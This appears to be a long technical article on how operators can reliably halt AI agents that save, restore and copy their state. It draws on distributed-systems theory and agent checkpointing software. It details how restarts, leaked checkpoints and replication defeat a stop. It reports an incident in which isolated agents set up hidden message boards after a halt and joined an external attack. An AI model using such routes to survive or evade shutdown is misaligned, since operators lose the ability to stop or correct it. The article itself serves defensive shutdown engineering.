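# Shutdown guarantees for AI agents that can save and copy their own state

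## What it means to halt an agent that can be copied

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, memory and credentials that let it carry out a task over many steps. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and may need to stop it. An ordinary program is easy to stop because its work ends when the operating system ends its process. Many agents, however, save their state as they go so that a crash does not lose hours of work. Another process can resume the task from that saved state, and two processes can do so at once. The question of what an operator can guarantee about stopping such an agent therefore belongs largely to distributed systems, the branch of computing that studies machines working together over a network while any of them may fail.

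Suppose a company runs an agent that checks supplier invoices against orders and pays them through the company's payment gateway. After every step, the surrounding software writes a checkpoint, a saved record from which the agent can resume. At 14:00 the agent starts paying invoices twice, and an engineer kills its process. At 14:01 a scheduler, a program that keeps services running, detects that the process is missing and restarts the agent from the last checkpoint. The double payments continue. The scheduler worked as designed, because it does not distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash.

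### The parts of an agent

The process that the engineer removed was only one part of the agent. The model only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that when a model "sends an email", it outputs a request, which a program with access to the account carries out. Besides the model and this program, the agent needs a memory of what it has done and credentials for the services it uses. All four can be on different machines.

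The AI developer Anthropic deliberately separated an agent's history from the programs that run it in its hosted agent service. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company first put everything except the model into one container, an isolated environment holding a program and its files. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then split the agent into a log of everything that has happened, a "harness" that calls the model and passes on its tool requests, and a sandbox where the agent's code runs. It also moved credentials for outside services to a vault that the sandbox cannot reach. When a harness crashes now, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the service can also reconstruct a whole run from its log at any point.

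This is good engineering, and it gives an operator more places to intervene. Closing the vault, for example, cuts off the agent's access without anyone having to find the harness. But the agent is no longer a single process. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that replication changes the unit of shutdown, because stopping one instance is different from stopping the process that continues across instances. The paper lists incomplete shutdown under replication among the risks that its experiments did not test.

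*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that comes close to a real example. Agents that were meant to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used a shared software repository as a message board. Within two days after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents had built another board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike in the 14:01 failure, these agents were new rather than restored from checkpoints, so the incident shows that an activity can continue after the processes that began it have stopped.

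### Four levels of halting

"Halted" can mean at least four things. In the table, a copy is any running or saved instance from which the agent's work could continue, and an effect is a change the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment or a sent message.

| Level | What must hold | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effects stopped | No copy can cause a further effect through the systems covered. | The gateway refuses every request from the agent. The scheduler still restores it at 14:01, and it runs on, preparing payments that go nowhere. |
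| Restart prevented | No supervisor, queue or schedule brings the agent back. | The engineer deletes the agent's job from the scheduler. The checkpoint stays on disk, and a week later a colleague investigating the double payments loads it by hand. |
| Restoration prevented | No saved state can become a working agent. | The company had encrypted its checkpoints and now destroys the only key. The colleague's copy, already running on a test machine, carries on from its own working memory. |
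| All copies removed | No running or saved copy exists anywhere. | The colleague shuts down the test machine and wipes it. The level holds if no other machine has a copy. |

Judging whether an agent's effects have stopped requires defining when an effect happens. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines this as the commit point, after which the tool cannot take the action back on its own. An email reaches this point when the mail system accepts it, and a payment does when the request to capture it is sent. Once the operator sees a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run may pass the commit point. Khan tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks against rules of this kind, and none followed them fully. Some tool calls finished after the framework had reported the run cancelled, and some effects occurred after a reported timeout,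 so a "cancelled" message is weak evidence that effects such as payments have stopped.

Preventing a restart requires finding whatever supervises the agent. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for confining agents, deleting a sandbox cuts off its supervisor so that the frozen agent cannot resume, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). OpenShell also issues new credentials and voids the old ones whenever a sandbox restarts, which helps against stolen credentials. But an operator who revoked only the old credential and left the supervisor in place might find that the restarted agent has a valid new one.

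Restoration is harder to rule out because saved state tends to accumulate. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how agent systems store and reload checkpoints. In E2B, a service that provides sandboxes for agents, a snapshot persists until someone deletes it, and one snapshot can start several sandboxes. The original sandbox also keeps running after the snapshot is taken. The colleague's running copy in the table can also write a new checkpoint under a new key, which would make restoration possible again.

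Removing every copy of the agent does not secure all the levels below that one. Before 14:00 the agent may have instructed the bank to pay a supplier at 17:00, and the bank will pay even if no copy exists by then. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also observe that every process can be idle while a scheduled trigger or a prepared operation at some provider can still take effect. An operator who wants effects stopped therefore also has to account for work the agent handed over before the stop.

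### What a guarantee has to state

A usable guarantee is that a given level of halting will hold within time *T*, over a named set of systems, provided that certain assumptions are true. For the invoice agent, the guarantee might be that within ten seconds of the shutdown order, no copy can make a payment through the gateway, provided that every payment passes through the gateway and that the gateway's list of revoked agents survives a crash. This guarantee does not cover a payment route that bypasses the gateway, so the assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the mechanism.

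Computer scientists divide such claims into two kinds. A safety property means that something bad never happens, for example that no payment goes out after the gateway has blocked the agent. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for example that every copy eventually receives the stop order. A mechanism can provide one without the other. Khan's rules for a stop contain only safety properties, so a gate that held every payment forever would satisfy them. Zhu and Wang list eleven assumptions behind their procedure for withdrawing an agent's authority. Nine support the safety claim that no new protected effect can rely on that authority. The other two, which concern messages and evidence eventually arriving, are needed only to show that the procedure finishes.

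The deadline *T* lets an operator test the guarantee and an auditor check it. If the agent is supposed to stop within ten seconds, a payment that goes out at eleven seconds shows that the guarantee failed. A promise that the agent will stop "eventually" can never be proved false, because the agent might still stop later.

Whether anyone can justify a value for *T* depends on the network. A synchronous system has a known upper limit on how long messages and computing steps take. An asynchronous system has no such limit, so a message may take a millisecond or a week to arrive. Real networks usually stay within some limit but sometimes exceed it. Zhan and colleagues, who built a system for containing faulty agents spread over several sites, planned on control commands taking at most 400 milliseconds. This was cautious, since 99 per cent of confirmations in pilot runs had arrived within 329 milliseconds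 even at the slowest site. In the main runs, however, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds, so a guarantee that assumed 400 milliseconds would have been wrong. Their design remained safe because it keeps the affected work on hold until each site confirms, rather than relying on the estimate.

The worst case of delay is a partition, a break in communication that leaves parts of a system running but unable to reach each other. If the invoice agent's machine stops responding after the stop order, the engineer cannot tell whether the agent has stopped, the machine has crashed, or a cable has failed while the agent keeps working. A related uncertainty lies behind a theorem that Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved in 1982, as Lynch (2025) recounts in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*. They showed that machines in an asynchronous network cannot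 be sure of reaching agreement if even one of them may crash. The theorem applies when several machines have to agree on whether the order was given, or on which copy of an agent is current. It does not make halting impossible, because a single authority can issue the order without anyone's agreement.

Guarantees also depend on how parts may fail. A part with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending conflicting information to different observers. Lynch traces this line of research to aircraft altimeters, which had to agree on a reading even though one might be faulty. Even in a synchronous system where the only faults are crashes, reaching agreement despite up to *f* faulty machines takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case.

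For a stop order, it seems sensible to treat the company's own servers as liable to crash and the agent as potentially Byzantine, since an agent can write "I have stopped" and carry on. Zhu and Wang take roughly this approach. They let an adversary control the agent's planning and the agents it has enlisted, and they let the network stay partitioned indefinitely, but they trust the gateways through which effects pass. Zhan and colleagues assume less hostility. Their system targets faults and misbehaving agents that do not adapt to evade its controls. Both choices are reasonable, but a result obtained under the milder assumption does not establish protection against an agent that actively works around the controls.

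### Why distributed systems resist being stopped

Lynch dates her own work on the theory of distributed systems to 1976, and much of the field's effort since then has gone into keeping services running when their parts fail. Designers keep replicas, which are up-to-date copies that can take over from one another. They also retry failed requests, store pending work in queues that survive a power cut, and restart failed components. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) places the recovery of agents in this tradition, alongside research on taking consistent snapshots of several machines and rolling back to them after a failure. Its experiments use "restore latest" as the baseline policy, which the scheduler also followed at 14:01.

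To halt an agent that can be copied, the operator must reach every copy. If a stop order reaches each copy with 99 per cent reliability, and failures are independent, it reaches all of a hundred copies only about 37 per cent of the time. Replication makes a service dependable because a single surviving replica is enough to keep it running. With three replicas, each independently down one per cent of the time, the service is completely down about one millionth of the time. The same redundancy makes an agent harder to halt, unless the operator can act at some point that all the copies have to pass through.

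Replicated systems are an obstacle to halting an agent, but their designers have long had to keep an old replica from acting after a new one has taken over, and the methods they use also apply to agents.

### Three zones of control

What an operator can guarantee also depends on whose machines are involved. The first zone is the operator's own systems, which in the invoice case are the scheduler, the checkpoint store and the payment gateway. Here the company can cut power, change permissions and inspect the result. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tells Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He adds that isolating a system depends on defenders knowing where it is running. When an agent has copies, finding where they are running is most of the difficulty.

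Cooperating organisations make up another zone: the cloud company that rents out the servers, the model provider, the bank, and perhaps a supplier whose own agent has accepted a task from the invoice agent. Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. The technical standards have the same gap. Zhu and Wang note that in A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, an attempt to cancel a task does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, also depends on cooperation. The company can make requests of these organisations and require evidence by contract of what was done, but it cannot inspect their systems directly.

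Neither the operator nor its partners control the remaining machines, such as a rented server on which someone has loaded a leaked checkpoint. Vermeer calls stopping a system on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". No one can inspect every such machine, so a claim that all copies are gone cannot cover them. A claim of "effects stopped" can still hold for the systems the operator does control, because a gateway that blocks the invoice agent does so wherever the request comes from. The leaked copy may still run and do damage through other people's accounts, but it cannot pay an invoice through the company's gateway.

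## What an agent saves and how it is restored

A leaked checkpoint of the invoice agent could be a small file. English text averages roughly four characters per token, the unit in which language models read and write, so a transcript of 200,000 tokens takes up about 0.8 MB. That text, which sets this agent apart from others, would fit in an email attachment. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 TB, over a million times as much. They are hard to move, but thousands of other agents may be using the same ones.

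### The parts of the saved state

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry state from one session to the next. It calls an agent "always-on" if its present behaviour depends on such state, even if it does not run continuously. An always-on agent could run once a day and may have no process to kill between runs. The survey's inventory of state includes memories, task lists, permissions, credentials and the conditions that trigger an action. It puts payments made and messages sent in a separate category because the agent no longer controls them.

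For an agent like the one that pays invoices, the main parts are these:

| Part | Typical size | Location | Who can write it | Can work continue without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.8 MB for 200,000 tokens | A database or log | The harness, which adds model replies and tool results | Only from a summary, memory files or the original task |
| Memory files | Kilobytes to megabytes | Files or a database | The agent, and anyone with access to the store | Yes, but without what the agent noted earlier |
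| Sandbox file system | Megabytes to gigabytes | The disk of a container or virtual machine | Code that the agent runs | Usually, with the loss of unfinished files |
| Attention cache | 14 to 103 GB for 200,000 tokens in some large models | Memory of the servers that run the model | The software that runs the model | Yes, because the server can recompute it |
| Queued and scheduled work | Kilobytes per task | Queues, schedulers, outside services | The agent, other programs, staff | Yes, and some of this work can go ahead without the agent |
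| Credentials | Up to a few kilobytes each | A vault or configuration files | The operator and the services that issue them | The agent can plan but cannot use the services |
| Model weights | 1 TB for a trillion parameters at 8 bits | The model provider's servers | The model's developer | Yes, if another model takes over |

The transcript is the full record of messages, tool requests and results. The context, which is what the model receives on a given call, can be much shorter because a harness may replace older messages with a summary. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can still read back any part of the transcript, so clearing an agent's context does not stop it from resuming.

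Memory files are notes that an agent keeps for later. Other agents can read them too, so a line such as "invoice 118 still unpaid" may be enough for a new instance to take up the old task. Saving this kind of text takes very little space or time. *Turn* (2026), which describes a programming language for agents, reports that a complete saved state with 5,000 memory entries took up 203 KB and was saved and reloaded in under 7 milliseconds. Software can therefore write a checkpoint after every step, and old checkpoints accumulate unless someone sets a limit.

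The sandbox can hold far more data, but often only some of it matters. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that frees memory by tearing down sandboxes between actions and rebuilding them from a standard image. It does this only if the conversation and the record of progress are outside the sandbox, each action runs as a fresh process, and all files worth keeping are in designated directories. If the agent needs a server running in the background, the system leaves the sandbox in place. For an agent that meets the conditions, a missing sandbox does not mean that the agent has stopped.

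The attention cache is often the largest item that belongs to a single agent, yet the agent can do without it. For every token, a model computes numbers called keys and values, which it consults when it processes later tokens. Servers store them to avoid repeating the computation. In a common design, each token takes up

2 × *L* × *H* × *d* × *b* bytes,

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads per layer, *d* the length of the vector each head stores and *b* the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each. That gives 327,680 bytes per token, the figure in *KV-LTM* (2026), or 66 GB for 200,000 tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, and 516 KB for LLaMA-3.1 405B. The size of a model is a poor guide here. By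 the figures in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), 128,000 tokens would need 105 GB in the old and fairly small Llama-2-13B, but 8.8 GB in DeepSeek-V2.

Discarding the cache only delays the agent, because the server can rebuild it from the transcript. That could change if developers adopt the proposal in *KV-LTM* to keep each session's cache as a personal assistant's long-term memory. The operator would then have to account for the saved cache as well as the transcript, and the same model could continue the conversation from the cache alone.

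A copied checkpoint's abilities depend on where the agent's credentials are kept. In Anthropic's service, even the harness never holds them, because a proxy in front of the vault makes the calls to outside services. If the invoice agent instead keeps its bank key in a file in the sandbox, every snapshot of the sandbox contains the key.

According to *FengHuang* (2025), the weights of a model with 671 billion parameters take up over 1.34 TB at 16 bits per parameter, and about half that at 8 bits. Their size makes them slow to copy. But losing access to one model doesn't necessarily end the task, because the transcript is text that another model can read.

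Research on agents has concentrated on collecting state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving state, 200 with writing it and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that the state had influenced, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption. These counts come from one selection of papers, but the real imbalance may be larger because most of the search rounds targeted work on governance, rollback and deletion.

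### Checkpoints, logs and replay

The methods for restoring an agent long predate AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes two ways to restore a failed process. Checkpoint-based recovery loads a saved state and continues from there. Log-based recovery also records every event whose outcome the program does not determine, such as an incoming message. The program is deterministic between these events, so if it starts from the same state and receives the same events in the same order, it returns to the state it had before the crash.

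For an agent, the model's replies belong in this log, because the same question may get a different answer the second time. Suppose the invoice agent saves a snapshot after step 40 and crashes during step 47. Recovery then works as follows:

1. During normal running, the harness writes each model reply and tool result to storage that survives a crash, and acts on it only afterwards. This is a form of write-ahead logging.
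2. After the crash, a new process loads the snapshot from step 40.
3. The process replays steps 41 to 46, taking the replies and results from the log instead of calling the model and the tools again.
4. At step 47 the log ends, and the agent continues live.

Some systems can restore an agent without a snapshot. The workflow service of the AI company Mistral reruns the program from the beginning and reads the results of completed activities from a log, according to Mistral's *Events*. Deleting an agent's snapshots therefore does not prevent its restoration if the log survives.

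Step 47 is the weak point because if the agent sent a payment and crashed before logging the bank's reply, the log does not show whether the money went out. Elnozahy and colleagues discuss a related difficulty, the output commit problem. Some outputs cannot be undone, such as money dispensed by a cash machine, so before a system sends any output, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced it. AWS's *Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends attaching an idempotency key to each outside call, a unique label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a check at the tool boundary that returns the recorded response when a restored agent repeats a call.

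All these methods assume the saved state is worth restoring. The 2002 survey covers processes that fail by stopping and leaves out Byzantine faults. But when an operator kills an agent for misbehaving, the cause may be in the saved state. If something in the transcript led the invoice agent to pay twice, a faithful recovery restores that too.

### Why separately saved parts may not fit together

An agent spread over several machines cannot save all its parts at exactly the same instant, because the machines share no clock. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows what can go wrong, using two processes, *p* and *q*, that pass a single object back and forth. Here *p* could be the invoice agent, *q* could be the payment program, and the object could be a one-time approval to pay invoice 118.

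Suppose *p* saves its state while it holds the approval and then sends the approval to *q*. If the system records the channel between them while the approval is in transit, the combined record contains two approvals, one at *p* and one in the channel, and restoring it could pay the invoice twice. If the system instead records the channel before *p* sends the approval and saves *p* afterwards, the record contains no approval, and restoring it would leave the invoice unpaid. To avoid both errors, the records of *p* and the channel must reflect the same number of sent messages.

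Chandy and Lamport's algorithm achieves this with a marker, a special message that does not affect the work itself. Any process can begin by saving its own state. The rules are:

- After saving its state, a process sends a marker on each outgoing channel before any other message.
- A process that receives a marker and has not yet saved its state does so at once, and records that channel as empty.
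- A process that had already saved its state records, as the contents of that channel, whatever arrived on it after the save and before the marker.

Suppose *q* saves its state before receiving the approval, then sends a marker to *p*. Meanwhile, *p* sends the approval. When *q*'s marker arrives, *p* saves its state, also without the approval, and sends its own marker. Messages on a channel arrive in order, so *q* receives the approval before *p*'s marker and records it as in transit. The combined record contains exactly one approval, and neither process had to pause its work.

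Processes that save their state without coordination can lose much more work when one of them fails. If one returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to return to a point before the message arrived, which may force a third process back as well. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect, and it can take the whole system back to its starting state.

Some agent software restores files and history separately. Wu and colleagues report that Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the project files, the task history or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. None of these snapshots includes the bank's records, so a restored invoice agent may plan a payment the bank has already made.

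A restore can also erase a stop order. If the agent received the order as a message and a supervisor then loads a checkpoint from before the order arrived, the restored agent has no record of it. The operator therefore has to store the order somewhere that recovery does not roll back.

### What current agent software saves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. Some of its tests run for days. The table compares Inspect with Temporal, a durable-execution system that records a program's progress so the program can survive crashes; LangGraph, an agent framework; and E2B's sandboxes.

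| Software | What it saves | When | What it leaves out | How a run comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Messages, event history and chosen sandbox directories | By default, at the first turn boundary after every 500,000 tokens | Process memory, running tools, outside effects | Automatically, when Inspect retries the run |
| Temporal | A history of events | As the run progresses | Process memory and local files | A worker process replays the history |
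| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Workspace files and process memory | The application resumes the saved thread |
| E2B | Files, memory and running processes | When the application asks | Outside services | The application starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

According to AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect deletes checkpoints by default once an evaluation completes successfully. A run that an operator kills does not complete successfully, so its checkpoints remain. Inspect normally encrypts the saved sandbox files, but its alternative archive format stores them as plain data. Anyone with access to the checkpoint store could then read a key the agent had left in its home directory.

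Temporal caps a run's history at 51,200 events or 50 MB (*Workflow Execution limits*), so even the longest record is small. Wu and colleagues note that LangGraph sets no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

LangGraph's checkpointing does not restart a failed run by itself. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) points out that a library stops when its process does, so another program, called a supervisor, has to detect the failure and start the run again. The post promotes Restate, a product that does this, and presents the lack of a supervisor as a defect. But an operator who wants to halt an agent benefits from it, because killing the process ends the run unless someone has added a supervisor.

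A resumed run may also repeat work. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks using scripted programs in place of a model. After the operating system killed the process, LangGraph repeated steps it had already recorded, although it did not repeat them after a planned pause. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run skips completed work, but in the tests it reran completed steps that had outside effects. No two frameworks behaved alike. Killing an agent and letting it resume can therefore cause a double payment even if the agent was working correctly.

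Research systems save running programs as well as text and files. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that captures a sandbox's processes together with its file system. *DeltaBox* (2026) takes checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's reply, which hides the time they take. When the system in *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a second copy from a checkpoint, it removes any permissions that the operator has since revoked.

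### How recovery undoes a stop

In the 14:01 failure, a single scheduler restarted the invoice agent. A production system may contain several programs that would have done so.

One is a replica controller. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, groups them into units called pods and stores the number of pods that should exist. Kubernetes' *ReplicationController* explains that the controller starts more pods when there are too few, and replaces any that fail or that someone deletes. If the stored number is three and an engineer deletes all three pods, the controller starts three new ones. The newer ReplicaSet works the same way, and another controller, called a Deployment, usually manages it. If the engineer deletes only the ReplicaSet, the Deployment creates another.

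In a retry queue, a worker takes a task and confirms when it has finished. If no confirmation arrives in time, the queue gives the task to another worker. A forum thread, *Documentation of Workflow Task Timeout*, quotes Temporal's default timeout of 10 seconds, which exists mainly to detect a dead worker so that another can recover the run. An engineer who kills the invoice agent's worker may therefore see the agent return on a different machine within seconds.

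An agent can supervise its own sandbox. In Anthropic's service, the harness reports a dead container to the model as a failed tool call, and if the model retries, the service can set up a new container. An operator who kills the sandbox to stop the agent therefore leaves the agent to decide whether to restart it.

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, made this kind of recovery a design principle. They argued that software has to recover from crashes anyway, since crashes are unavoidable, and that a separate procedure for clean shutdown adds complexity. A clean restart can also be slower. In their informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds after a crash. A crash-only program therefore stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. It keeps important state in dedicated stores, and each request carries enough information for a new instance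 to continue processing it.

This design lets an operator halt an agent without the program's cooperation, because the off switch is entirely outside the program, for example a kill signal from the operating system or the power control of a virtual machine. However, the recovery software can work against the operator, since it may restart a component over a suspected fault.

### Changing the desired state first

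The remedy is to change the recorded desired state before killing any process. Unofficial Kubernetes, a mirror of the project's documentation, lists the steps for shutting down a ReplicationController: set the number of pods to zero, wait until every pod is gone, then delete the controller. Deleting only the controller can leave its pods running.

For the invoice agent, the engineer at 14:00 would take these steps:

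1. Set the number of instances to zero in the highest controller that stores it, which in Kubernetes is usually the Deployment.
2. Suspend the schedules that start new runs, and cancel the current run in the queue or workflow system so that no worker resumes it.
3. Kill any remaining processes from outside.
4. Wait longer than the longest retry interval, then check that nothing has come back.

If the engineer kills the processes before setting the desired number to zero, a replacement may start in the meantime, and even a brief run is long enough to pay another invoice. The engineer also has to change the number wherever the desired state is defined. Some deployment tools continually reapply a configuration file, so they would restore the old number unless the engineer edits the file too.

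These steps prevent a restart but not a restoration. In Inspect, for example, retrying the failed run would load its last checkpoint.

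## Sending a stop order to every copy

Setting the desired number of instances to zero works when one controller starts every copy. If copies run on many machines under separate supervisors, the operator has to get the order to each of them.

### How many copies have to stop

Suppose the set of copies is fixed and the operator has a complete list. The number that must stop depends on whether the copies need one another.

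Database replicas often depend on one another to keep working. A common design has 2*f* + 1 replicas and accepts a write only after a majority, *f* + 1 of them, has stored it. The service therefore survives *f* failures and halts at the next one. With five replicas, it halts when a third fails. Designers require a majority because any two majorities share at least one member. If a network fault splits the five replicas into groups of three and two, only the larger group can accept writes, so the two groups cannot accept conflicting ones.

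Stopping three replicas halts the database but deletes nothing. The data remains on the disks of the three stopped machines and on the other two replicas, though those two may lack the last few writes. If the database contains the invoice agent's log, someone can still restore the agent from it.

Copies of an agent usually don't need a majority to act. Each has its own transcript and can pay invoices alone, so all of them have to stop. In the earlier example, a single pass with 99 per cent reliability had only a 37 per cent chance of reaching all of a hundred copies. With a second pass to every copy, the chance that a given copy misses both is 0.01², or one in ten thousand, and the chance of reaching all hundred rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰, about 99 per cent. Four passes would give the same chance of reaching all of a million copies.

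However, repeating the order only helps when orders are lost at random. Suppose half the failures come from machines that stay disconnected throughout. Each copy then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being out of reach however often the operator tries, so the chance of reaching all hundred copies never exceeds 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 61 per cent. The calculation also assumes that no copy starts another between attempts.

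### The Two Generals problem

The operator could ask each copy to confirm the order, but the network may lose confirmations too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse the classic version of this problem, which they trace to a 1978 work by Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They win only if they attack together, and neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too. The generals communicate by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. If no message gets through, neither general attacks.

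General A proposes an attack at dawn but needs to know that the proposal arrived. General B sends a confirmation but needs to know that the confirmation arrived. No number of confirmations is enough. If some exchange of messages did work, the sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver would have to attack even if it did not arrive, so the exchange would also work without that message. Repeating this argument removes every message, but without any messages B never learns of the plan.

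The proof assumes that the network may permanently stop delivering messages at any moment, and that a general who receives nothing cannot rule out that none of their own messages arrived. Under the same assumptions, no protocol can even guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. If messages are likely enough to arrive, a protocol can achieve this with high probability.

Stopping an agent is easier than coordinating an attack because a copy that receives the order should stop regardless of what the others do. If only half the copies stop, the operator is still better off, whereas an army that attacks with only half its force is defeated. The theorem would apply if the operator needed either all the copies to stop or none of them. For example, if one copy makes payments and another reverses duplicate payments, stopping only the second would be worse than stopping neither.

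The remaining obstacle to an ordinary stop order is that a copy no message reaches will not receive it. If a confirmation arrives, the operator knows that the copy received the order, but there is no guarantee that one will arrive.

### The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied consensus, in which processes that may start with different values have to settle on one of them, either 0 or 1. Their network is more reliable than the generals' messenger, because it delivers every message correctly and exactly once. The difficulty comes from other assumptions:

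- The system is asynchronous, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts.
- Each process is deterministic, meaning that its state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- One process may crash without warning, and the others cannot detect the crash.
- Processes may never decide on different values, and both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes.

Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee that any process ever decides. The proof shows that the system can remain forever in states from which both outcomes are still possible.

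The proof begins by finding an undecided starting state. The possible starting states can be arranged in a row so that each differs from the next in only one process's value. If every starting state had a predetermined outcome, a state leading to 0 would be next to one leading to 1 somewhere in the row. But the process whose value differs might crash before doing anything. The other processes then couldn't tell the two states apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

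From any undecided state, an adversary who controls the delays can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the system undecided. Otherwise, as Lynch explains, the outcome would at some point depend on the order in which two messages arrive at a single process. If that process then crashed, the others could not know which message came first, yet they would have to decide differently in the two cases. The adversary can therefore deliver every message without the system ever deciding. No process has to crash in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the processes cannot simply wait for one that may have crashed.

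The theorem does not rule out shutdown, because it concerns a choice between two outcomes that are both possible. Fischer and colleagues explicitly exclude the trivial protocol in which every process always chooses 0, and a shutdown closely resembles that protocol. Once a valid order exists, stopping is the only correct response, so the copies have nothing to decide among themselves.

Even for problems that do require consensus, the theorem does not rule out practical solutions. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson pointed to more realistic assumptions about timing and to protocols that finish with probability 1 rather than with certainty. Borrill (2026), in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet*, likewise stresses that the theorem describes a model rather than a law of physics. The essay promotes a network technology intended to remove unbounded delays, but it wrongly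 says that the Two Generals result also depends on such delays. Halpern and Moses's proof holds even if both generals have perfect clocks, as long as messages can get lost.

### Why a permanent stop flag needs no consensus

An operator can turn the order into a flag that nobody can lower once someone has raised it. The harness around each copy stores the flag, checks it before every action and passes it on. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, describe a theorem that explains why this works without consensus. A program *P* is monotonic if, for any sets of inputs *S* and *T*,

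*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but can never take one back. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can produce consistent results across many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means waiting to hear from other machines before acting, even when a machine already has all the data it needs.

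Hellerstein and Alvaro compare deadlock detection with garbage collection. In a deadlock, processes wait for one another in a circle. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, because no later message can make the circle disappear. Garbage collection deletes data that nothing refers to any longer. A machine has to check with all the others before it deletes an object, because one of them may still refer to it.

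A copy that has a valid stop order can stop immediately, even if other messages are still on their way, so the stop flag resembles the deadlock. But a claim that every copy has stopped resembles garbage collection, because one unchecked running copy makes it false.

Monotonic programs also work without a list of the machines in the network, so a stop flag can reach a copy missing from the operator's inventory as long as another copy is in contact with it.

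A forged or mistaken stop flag ends the run permanently, so copies should accept only orders that carry the operator's digital signature. The operator also has to keep the flag for a long time, because if the operator discards it while an old checkpoint still exists, a copy restored from that checkpoint will find no stop order. Databases have the same problem with tombstones, the markers that record that an item was deleted. Tombstones take up space, but a database can discard them only after all its machines agree that it is safe.

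### How fast the flag spreads

Gossip is a simple way to spread the flag. In its "push" version, every copy that has the flag sends it to one randomly chosen copy in each round. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, calculate that the flag reaches all *n* copies after an expected

log₂ *n* + ln *n*

rounds, give or take a constant. At first the number of copies with the flag roughly doubles each round, which accounts for log₂ *n*. Towards the end, most messages go to copies that already have it. A copy without the flag then has about a 37 per cent chance that nobody picks it in a given round, so the number still without it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per round. This adds ln *n*.

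If each message gets through only with probability *p*, the expected time rises to log₁₊ₚ *n* + (1/*p*) ln *n*. In the faster "push-pull" version, copies without the flag also ask a random partner for it. The table gives the number of rounds from the formulas, without the constant.

| Copies | Push | Push, half of messages fail | Push-pull | Push-pull, half of messages fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
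| 100 | 11 | 21 | 6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 31 | 9 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 62 | 16 | 32 |

With one round per second, push gossip would reach a thousand copies in about 17 seconds, or in about half a minute if half the messages failed. The chance of needing *r* rounds more than expected falls exponentially with *r*.

These results assume that any copy can contact any other and that messages fail independently. A copy with no connection to the rest will never get the flag. The total number of messages in push gossip also grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, faster than the number of copies, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010). *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) notes that the participants typically do not know when everyone has the message. The operator therefore gets no confirmation from the spreading itself.

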